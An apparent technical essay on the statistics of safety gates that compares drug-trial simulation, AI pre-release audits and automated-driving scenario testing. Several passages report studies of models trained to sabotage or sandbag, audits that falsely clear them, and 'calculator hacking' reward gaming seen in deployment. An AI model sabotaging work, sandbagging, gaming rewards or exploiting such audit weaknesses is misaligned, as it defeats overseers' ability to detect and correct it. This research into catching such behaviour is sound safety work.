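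That figure has no matching estimate of power, because every model in the set had a planted flaw. An auditor who flags every model will catch all the unsafe ones, so the test set needs clean models too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both models that hid their abilities and decoys that did not. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after they were allowed to train them.

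Anthropic's pre-release audit did better on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. So the way a gate combines its results can cause a false clearance even after the tests have found the problem.

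*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) includes enough cases to estimate roughly how often auditors clear sabotaged work and flag benign work. The auditors, who examined records of research work, flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones, giving a false clearance rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 35%. If only 1% of real cases involve sabotage and these rates stay the same, just 1.6% of flagged cases will involve sabotage. About 0.7% of cleared cases will also involve sabotage, compared with 1% of all cases before the audit, so clearing a case only slightly reduces the probability that it was sabotaged.

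Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 small models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, added 8 clean models, and had GPT-6 Astra audit each one three times by querying it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). But it also produced more than 11 checkable reports of problems per audit, and 60% of those failed a check that the researchers had specified in advance. A gate that rejected any model with a reported problem would probably reject most clean models. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, which suggests that the flaws were easy to find. Each model had only 25 inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts any text.

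### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

These detection rates apply to deliberately planted flaws. There are reasons to think that natural flaws, which arise by accident in ordinary training, are harder to find, and other reasons to think they are easier.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw in a model affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Tools that inspect a model's internals still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. Blending the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards,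 as is usual. Training a fresh model to imitate one with the quirk generally made the quirk much harder still to find.

So the usual planted flaws may be too easy to find, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias in the other direction. Planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. One published set scored 86% of the original model's level on chat quality and 47% on how natural its reasoning looked. When they retrained these models more gently, a simple internal-inspection tool tended to get better at identifying the planted rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. They therefore want researchers to check that a model organism shows the flaw, keeps its abilities and sounds natural.

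Taylor and colleagues also note that their flawed models came from people trying to fool the auditors, and that an accidental flaw might be easier to catch.

I would expect no single correction factor to fix this, since nobody knows the direction of the error, let alone its size.

It is better to treat the planting method as another nuisance parameter, by testing an audit on flaws planted in several ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average. In AuditBench, average detection across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training recipe to 22.2% for the hardest. Detection of individual behaviours varied even more. The investigator noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 with a tool for writing the opening words of the model's answers.

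Even the worst result covers only the kinds of flaw that researchers thought to plant. Anthropic's agents also found unplanned behaviours in its Claude 4 models, so the methods work on some natural flaws. But nobody knows how many the agents missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate for natural flaws.

### Whether a proof could replace the tests

Some researchers think developers should aim for more than a low error rate. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

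The argument for proof is that it covers every situation the world model allows, while tests only sample a system's behaviour. This matters most for rare disasters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a theorem that, for any fixed testing budget, there is a harm rate below which even a perfect score is not informative evidence of safety. A few thousand tests could not come close to confirming a limit of one in ten million per year, such as the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A safety case with such a limit needs another kind of evidence, and proof is an obvious candidate.

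The main doubt is whether anyone can write the specification and the world model for a general-purpose system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional engineers design to a precise specification and can list the hazards in advance. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour shifts with prompts, further training and context. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to include how those people react.

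This objection is strong in open settings but much weaker in closed ones. A developer could plausibly prove that the software around an AI model never sends a payment without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. The proof wouldn't show that the person approves only sensible payments. A proof covers every case within its world model, while a simulation covers only some of the cases within its data-generating model, but neither helps if the model it relies on is wrong.

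Most existing proofs cover narrow properties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts statistical certification with formal verification, which gives "deterministic, absolute proofs of network properties". Proving that a network has a certain property, such as giving the same answer when the input changes slightly, falls far short of proving that it is safe to release. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on how accurately small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, pick the largest of a few numbers. This is real progress on verifying trained networks, but that task, unlike "do no serious harm", has a complete mathematical definition.

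Lee and colleagues count formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for a safety case, which seems about right for now. Feakins and colleagues add that testing, too, was never meant to be the whole argument. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

Proof is more practical for the test procedure than for the AI system. The 4.4% in the two-look example is a mathematical result, given independent tests and a perfect grader. Zhou and colleagues prove something similar for audits with no fixed plan, where simulation can't help because there is no rule to repeat. Their auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, test by test, that the system will fall below the required standard. If the system meets the standard everywhere, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake $E$ satisfies

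$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha \text{ when the auditor stops}) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor can report a weak spot once the stake has grown twentyfold. Under this rule, the auditor will wrongly report one in a sound system at most 5% of the time, however they chose the tests or decided when to stop. A second set of bets, against the auditor's null, limits the risk of wrongly declaring that the system has passed the audit in the same way. Both guarantees cover only errors due to chance, so a grader who overlooks failures can still invalidate the second.

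## How many simulated runs are needed

A simulated error rate is an estimate, so simulating the same trial again with new random numbers would give a slightly different count of wrong conclusions. Statisticians call this uncertainty Monte Carlo error, and it shrinks as the number of repetitions grows. Repeating a simulated drug trial costs almost nothing, but extra runs of a real AI model can be the main expense of a test, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear at all.

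### The precision of a simulated error rate

Score each repetition 1 if the trial reaches a wrong conclusion and 0 if it doesn't. If the true error rate is $p$, the score has mean $p$ and variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent scores divides the variance by $N$, so the standard error of the simulated rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. The table applies this to a true error rate of 2.5%. Its last column gives the highest estimate whose 95% interval lies entirely below 2.5%.

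| Repetitions | 95% interval | Highest estimate clearly below 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.0 percentage point | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | ±0.3 | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 | 2.4% |

FDA suggests 100,000 repetitions per scenario and considers the resulting precision of ±0.1 point sufficient in most cases. ICH gives the same number in its draft and wants sponsors to justify the number they choose.

FDA accepts fewer repetitions in some cases. If the grid of scenarios is particularly fine and every estimate is below the limit, 10,000 might be enough, presumably because neighbouring scenarios have similar error rates, so each estimate can be checked against those around it. A smaller number is also generally acceptable when the upper end of the 95% interval is below the limit. Estimates of power need less precision. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% power is accurate to within 0.8 percentage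 points, and few decisions would depend on a difference that small.

The number of scenarios matters too, because the sponsor has to report the worst one. Suppose a design has a true error rate of 2.4% in each of 20 scenarios. With 10,000 repetitions per scenario, the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 2.7%, so a sound design will usually appear to exceed the limit. With 100,000 repetitions, the highest estimate averages about 2.5%.

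Calibrating a design to just under its error limit leaves little room for simulation error. The statisticians calibrated the Goldilocks design for SHINE with 10,000 repetitions, so if the simulated error rate was just below 2.5%, the true rate in that scenario could be as high as 2.8%. Tuning a threshold on one set of repetitions also tends to favour a value that happened to look good in that set. A fresh set gives a fair check, provided the sponsor doesn't keep drawing new sets until one passes.

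FDA prefers that each scenario use a different random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If all scenarios shared a seed, an unusual set of simulated patients could, by chance, lower all the estimates together.

*Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) cites a 2021 FDA progress report in which regulators requested additional simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies. Extra repetitions make the estimate for each scenario more precise, but conditions between the simulated scenarios need a separate kind of bound.

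### When no failures appear

The standard error formula is misleading when a model fails in none of $N$ runs, which is the result AI developers most hope to see. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, which would imply certainty even after a single run without a failure.

The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this by working backwards from the count. Suppose a tester sees $k$ failures in $N$ independent runs. The 95% upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

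$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

With no failures, only the first term remains, so

$$(1-p_U)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can put the failure rate below about 0.3%. The next table gives the number of runs needed for three different limits on the failure rate.

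| Failures seen | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 runs | about 3,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 | 473 runs | about 4,700 | about 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 runs | about 6,300 | about 6.3 million |

A gate that requires 299 clean runs has a 5% false clearance rate for a system that fails in 1% of runs. It also has low power, because a system that fails half as often has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing one or two failures raises the power, but the tester must choose the allowance in advance and do more runs.

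Even the strictest limit in the table may be too loose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 failures per billion queries.

### Runs that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Simulated trials are, since each one uses fresh random numbers. AI test runs rarely are, because testers usually write a limited number of templates (basic test situations) and produce many runs from each by changing the names, rewording the request or running the same prompt again. If a model mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle others too. A model set to always choose its most likely next word will normally give the same answer each time, so repeating a prompt adds no information.

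Suppose a tester runs 50 templates 20 times each, 1,000 runs in all, and the correlation between runs of the same template is 0.3. A correlation of 0 would mean that the result of one run gives no clue to the others, and 1 would mean that all runs of a template turn out alike. Each run shares its template with 19 others, and each of these adds 0.3 to the variance relative to independent runs. The variance of the average is therefore $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$ times as large, and the effective number of runs is

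$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{6.7} \approx 150,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per template and $\rho$ is the correlation.

More runs of the same templates barely help, because the effective number approaches $50/0.3$, or about 167, as $m$ grows and can't exceed it. Running 1,000 unrelated templates once each would give an effective number of 1,000.

If none of the 1,000 runs failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%. With an effective number of 150, the bound rises to about 2%. This is a rough guide, because the formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures. A test with no failures also can't show how failures cluster, so the tester has to take the correlation from other tests or assume the worst case, in which each template either always fails or never does. The 1,000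 runs then count as 50, and the bound is about 6%.

A correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic for some behaviours. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

Statisticians have had the tools for this problem for decades, but AI researchers were slow to use them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply them to language models, including clustered standard errors, which account for related test items. The paper introducing the software library *evalci* (2026) cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones evaluators typically report. If the standard error is three times as large, the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many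 independent runs. The library's developers say that its methods are all decades old and that evaluators lacked a convenient tool for using them.

Some recent evaluations are much larger and more careful. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. The analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Before checking their predictions for GPT-5.4, the researchers set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 independent conversations with no cases.

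Williams and colleagues also avoid reporting a rate of zero. For $K$ cases in $N$ conversations, they estimate the rate as $(K+\tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$, so no cases in 100,000 conversations gives 0.0005%. That estimate is reasonable for comparing models, but a safety case should use the 95% upper bound, which is six times higher.

Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from too few simulated conversations. Running more would have made the estimates more precise but would not have corrected these errors. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common in real use as predicted.

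### What the runs cost

An ordinary laptop can simulate the two-look trial 100,000 times in about a second, because each repetition needs only two random numbers. But FDA notes that simulations of Bayesian adaptive trials can be particularly resource-intensive, since the analyses inside each simulated trial may need extensive computation. If one repetition took a second, 100,000 would take 28 hours on one processor, and six scenarios would take a week. A sponsor can cut this to hours by renting more processors.

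The price of a long agent run, in which an AI model works through a task with software tools, depends heavily on the model and the task. If, for illustration, each run costs $5 and takes one hour, showing that the failure rate is below 1% would cost about $1,500, and showing that it is below 0.1% would cost about $15,000. A limit of one in a million would cost about $15 million and take about 340 years of running time, spread over many machines. Even at a tenth of the price per run, that limit would cost $1.5 million, and the developer might have to pay it again after changing the model.

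So a developer can usually afford to establish a limit of 1% or 0.1% by direct testing, even for agents. Single replies are cheaper, so OpenAI could analyse more than a million of them, but a limit of one in a million is hard to establish even for single replies. For lower limits, the developer needs a method that gets more information from each run.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to undo the distortion. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real use and $q(x)$ in the test, then

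$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model fails on } x\}\right].$$

Suppose a model leaks data only when a request contains a phrase found in one in a million real requests. Testers include the phrase in one test request in ten. Out of 1,000 test requests, about 100 cause a leak, and each leak counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is $100 \times (1/100{,}000) / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would take 100 million requests to produce as many leaks.

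The testers must know both probabilities for each input they use, and they must give every kind of failing input some chance of appearing. If a second phrase also causes leaks and the testers never include it, the estimate omits those leaks with no sign that they are missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if testers sample a kind of failure too rarely, the weights can become extremely large, so that the estimate varies wildly or collapses.

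Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three very small language models. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next word or word fragment when given random inputs. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs and obtained the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of only about 65,000 runs.

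On the largest of the three models, the best importance sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for guessing the same well-chosen number every time. That improvement is modest for such a simple task. The inputs came from a formula that gave their exact probabilities, and the "failure" was a single word fragment. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

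They also tried a method that doesn't search for failures. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. About 65,000 records yield more than 4 billion combinations. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but there is a good argument for pursuing it. A model could have a trigger that works like a password. No search would find it, so a search-based method would give an estimated failure rate of zero.

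*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton's accuracy figures came from estimates adjusted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs. A developer making a safety case should probably prefer the overestimates, since an estimate of zero could get a dangerous system approved.

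Angell and colleagues studied more realistic failures by examining whole answers to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. To estimate such rates with less computation, they altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted them. They also mixed in some of the original model's behaviour so that any answer the original could give remained possible.

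The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. This is strong evidence that the method works for rates of that size, but weaker evidence that it works for much rarer failures, because the comparison used only 10,000 samples per request. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack, and it estimates the risk for one request at a time.

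### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more likely ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth. The tester keeps the most severe cases at each level, generates variations on them to measure what fraction reaches the next level, and multiplies the fractions to estimate the probability of the rare event.

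*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only their prompts and answers. As few as 200 runs were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. Length suits the method because it increases gradually, so the tester can tell when a prompt is getting closer to failure. A harmful action that either happens or doesn't would need some other measure of how close the model came.

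The researchers generated the prompts from random numbers, as sequences of word fragments, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the method they used. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour will occur in use.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed predicting failures that the test was too small to contain. They start from the fact that a query can be risky even if the model answers it safely the first time. Its elicitation probability is the share of repeated answers that would show the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

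$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives a forecast of the worst score among $n$ queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Extending the line gives 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could then expect to see a fairly dangerous query after release, even if every test answer was harmless.

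Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, mostly using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They did not test forecasts that extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking them at the scale of a real release would be too expensive.

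*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. Results on the common prompts may give no hint of the dangerous ones.

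Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is only weak evidence of safety.

Importance sampling and stepwise methods work by causing many failures, which could do harm during the test if a capable agent is connected to real tools. Extrapolation doesn't depend on causing many failures, so Schwarzer and Niekum keep it and train the model to make its forecasts more accurate. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a maze-like grid with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

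## Choosing scenarios and showing that they cover enough

More repetitions can't make up for a scenario the sponsor left out. The sponsor has to decide which sets of assumptions to simulate and defend the choice. In FDA's cancer example, the trial compares deaths within two years on a new drug and on placebo, and the cancer normally kills half of its patients in about six months.

The drug is useless if the death rate is the same in both arms, and that rate could be 5%, 50%, 99%, 99.01% or any of infinitely many other values. Once doctors have ruled out placebo death rates below 75%, the sponsor simulates six of the remaining scenarios, with death rates of 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99% in both arms. If the estimated Type I error rate is below 2.5% in all six, FDA could accept this as sufficient evidence that the Type I error rate is below 2.5% for every death rate from 75% to 99%.

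The 75% floor leaves some room for better care or healthier patients. If half of the surviving patients die every six months, as expected, about 94% will have died after two years. A two-year death rate of 75% would mean that patients typically survive for roughly a year, twice as long as expected. If only 50% of the placebo patients in the real trial die, typical survival is about four times as long as expected. The doctors' reason for ignoring low death rates then no longer holds, and FDA requires more simulations.

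### Range and fineness

In its draft, ICH asks sponsors to justify that a grid's range covers all plausible scenarios and that its points are close enough together. To justify the range, sponsors should use all the relevant information they have, such as earlier trials, publications and expert opinion, and check it for biases. The scenarios include operational assumptions, such as enrolment and dropout rates, although sponsors may have more control over these.

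The spacing matters because an error rate can rise and fall again between two grid points. Suppose a trial concludes that a treatment works whenever its success rate exceeds the control arm's by a fixed margin, and the sponsor sets the margin so that the error rate is 2.5% when 20% of patients in both arms recover. The error rate is also 2.5% at 80%, because the variance $p(1-p)$ is the same. At 50% the variance is larger, and the error rate is 5.8%. A grid with points only at 20% and 80% would miss this peak. A competent statistician would prevent it by adjusting the margin for the variance, but a complex design can have peaks that nobody expects.

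Sponsors can sometimes avoid simulating a fine grid of scenarios by showing that the error rate is monotonic in some quantity, meaning that it only rises, or only falls, as that quantity increases. The worst case is then at one end of the range, so they need to simulate only that end. The two-look gate for AI systems had this property, with its worst case at a failure rate of exactly 1%. In drug trials, the same reasoning usually lets sponsors skip scenarios in which the drug does harm, since a harmful drug is less likely than a useless one to look beneficial.

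Other mathematical arguments can eliminate an unknown. If a trial tests several outcomes, its overall error rate depends on how they are correlated, and FDA says these correlations can be too complex to simulate. With some standard corrections for multiple tests, the sponsor can argue that treating the outcomes as independent gives an upper bound on the overall error rate.

Without such arguments, the grid of scenarios grows very quickly with the number of unknowns. At six values per unknown, one unknown gives six scenarios, four give 1,296, and ten give about 60 million. Sponsors therefore tend to simulate a short list of combinations they expect to matter. An obvious first choice is the scenario in which no treatment works for anyone.

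### Two designs with worst cases elsewhere

Yang and colleagues checked how well that choice works by mapping the error rates of two Bayesian designs across their whole range of unknowns. They simulated the designs at a fine grid of points and mathematically bounded the error rates between those points.

The first design is a basket trial, which tests one treatment in several groups of patients. This one has four groups of 35 patients, distinguished by a biomarker (a biological measurement). The statistical model shares information between groups, so good results in one group raise the estimates for the others. The treatment counts as effective in a group if the probability of benefit there exceeds 85%. The error rate is the chance of wrongly declaring the treatment effective in at least one group.

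The settings came from a 2013 paper by Berry and colleagues, who had tuned a similar design to have a low error rate when the treatment works in no group. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the error rate is well controlled in that scenario, but their upper bound on it reached 60% for some other combinations of effects across the groups. One peak occurs when the treatment works very well in one group and not at all in the other three, because the successful group raises the other groups' estimates above the threshold. Another occurs when the treatment works in two of the four groups.

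The 60% partly reflects a lenient 85% threshold and a design that nobody had tuned to control errors in these scenarios. Even with no sharing, each useless group would pass roughly 15% of the time, so at least one of three would pass about 39% of the time. Berry and colleagues had simulated both kinds of scenario themselves, so a short list chosen by people who understood the design did include the scenarios with high error rates. But a reviewer who saw only the scenario with no effect anywhere would have been misled. Sharing lowers the error rate there, because four disappointing groups pull one another's estimates down, but raises it when one group does well.

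An FDA official suggested the second design as a case study. It compares three treatments with a control, can drop poor treatments along the way, and may select one for a second stage. Yang and colleagues calibrated it to keep the error rate below 2.5% for every combination of success rates between about 27% and 73%. The error rate was highest when the control and two treatments had a success rate of 62% and the third treatment had 27%, rather than when all four arms were equal, as one might expect. The bad arm makes the results look more varied, so the model shares less information between arms, and the other useless treatments are more likely to pass by chance. Testing only scenarios without a harmful treatment would have missed this.

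The bad arm's 27% was also the lowest success rate in the range. When the worst case lies on the edge of a range, the range may be too narrow. Yang and colleagues found that the error rate rose to about 3.1% if the third arm did even worse. That excess is small, and doctors might reasonably rule out a treatment that cuts the success rate from 62% to below 27%, but they would have to make that argument explicitly.

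AI release gates can have the same weakness if they combine results across areas of use. Suppose a gate runs 100 tests in each of ten areas and clears any system with 20 or fewer failures in total. A system that fails 5% of the time in every area will average 50 failures and almost never pass. A system that fails 10% of the time in one area and never elsewhere will average 10 failures and pass more than 99% of the time. A developer who simulated only systems of the first kind would estimate a false clearance rate close to zero.

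### How driving engineers build scenarios

Approval by scenario is most developed in automated driving. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive itself. The simplest test, driving within this domain and counting the deaths, would take a very long time. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of driving. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one car driving day and night.

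*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the PEGASUS project replaced testing based on distance driven with testing based on scenarios. Engineers begin with a type of event, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. They set a range for each quantity that can vary, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. They then choose particular values and run the resulting scenarios in simulation, on a test track or on the road. Some researchers find the types of event by sorting recordings of real traffic into clusters of similar movements.

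The EU rules include a minimum set of scenarios, with numerical limits for many of them. For example, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h. For another road user who cuts into the vehicle's lane, the limit is a time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed. The vehicle must avoid the collision if this time is longer than

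$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed and $\beta$ is the strongest braking, normally 6 m/s². The first term is the time to collision needed to lose that speed under full braking. The vehicle also has $\rho = 0.1$ seconds to start braking and $\tau = 0.3$ seconds to build up to full force. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds. At 60 km/h it is 1.64 seconds, or 3.63 seconds for a vehicle with standing passengers, which has to brake more gently. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

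The formula reduces an endless variety of cut-ins to a curve along which the hardest required cases lie. This is a monotonicity argument, because extra time should only make braking easier. It is convincing for the brakes but less convincing for the software that recognises cyclists, which might succeed at 10 metres and fail at 40. The manufacturer therefore also needs tests well away from the curve.

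Manufacturers must also generate scenarios beyond those on the list to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The rules describe two sources for these scenarios, recorded data and experts' systematic analysis of what could go wrong. Critical scenarios should not be limited to values already found in databases. In FDA's example, medical experts use past records to narrow the range, whereas the EU expects experts to extend it beyond the records.

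### Measuring coverage

*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as how fully a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible within the operating domain. Nobody can list them all, so engineers measure a narrower kind of coverage.

One approach divides the range of each quantity into bins and counts how many bins the tests have filled. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for five quantities that affect the risk of a collision. It combines the results in a weighted index and pairs the index with a separate measure of completeness. Scoring quantities one at a time can overstate coverage. With ten bins for each of five quantities, ten well-chosen scenarios could fill every bin and score 100%, but they would cover only 10 of the 100,000 combinations. The basket trial's dangerous scenarios were combinations of values, which such a score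 can miss.

Testers can also count the starting situations or requirements they have tested, two options listed in *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). All such counts depend on a list that somebody wrote, so a high score shows only that the tests cover that list.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from De Gelder and colleagues for checking whether scenarios cover enough. The first estimates how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the second estimates how much of the real driving data fits into the catalogue of scenario categories. The second is probably more useful to a sceptical reviewer, because driving that fits no category is direct evidence that the catalogue is incomplete. However, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*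 (2025) objects that the method relies on tags chosen by experts and can't detect a new kind of scenario that the tags don't describe.

The same paper describes an approach by Hauer and colleagues that treats traffic recordings as independent random draws. If a category accounts for a share $p$ of all scenarios, the chance that it is missing from $N$ recordings is $(1-p)^N$. For a category that makes up one scenario in 10,000, about 30,000 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 20 such categories, about 60,000 recordings are needed for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The analyst has to assume a probability for any unseen category, and a rarer one could still be missing.

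### Driving rules in 2026

A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month later, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The rules will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the countries object. This timing matches the January 2027 target that a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

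The UN regulation requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, says the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers therefore have to make their own case that they have covered enough scenarios, which makes the reviewer's powers more important. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed letting approval authorities name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request more tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose confirmatory scenarios inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it. A test outside the domain can show whether the vehicle detects that it has left the conditions it can handle.

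The EU's 2022 rules remain in force and limit registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this limit for automated valet parking only. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and the scenario list is very specific. For example, testers place the smallest road user that the system is claimed to detect behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the centre of a parking space. The authority can demand additional scenarios from within the operating domain. The Commission said it started with parking because the technology was ready and other vehicle rules now allowed it. A slow vehicle in a car park also faces unusually few scenarios, which makes it easier to argue that the tests cover them.

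ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes voluntary standards on the same subject. ISO 34502 (2022) gives a framework for evaluating safety by scenario. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The goal is to reduce the number that are both hazardous and unknown.

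### What the scenarios are for an AI agent

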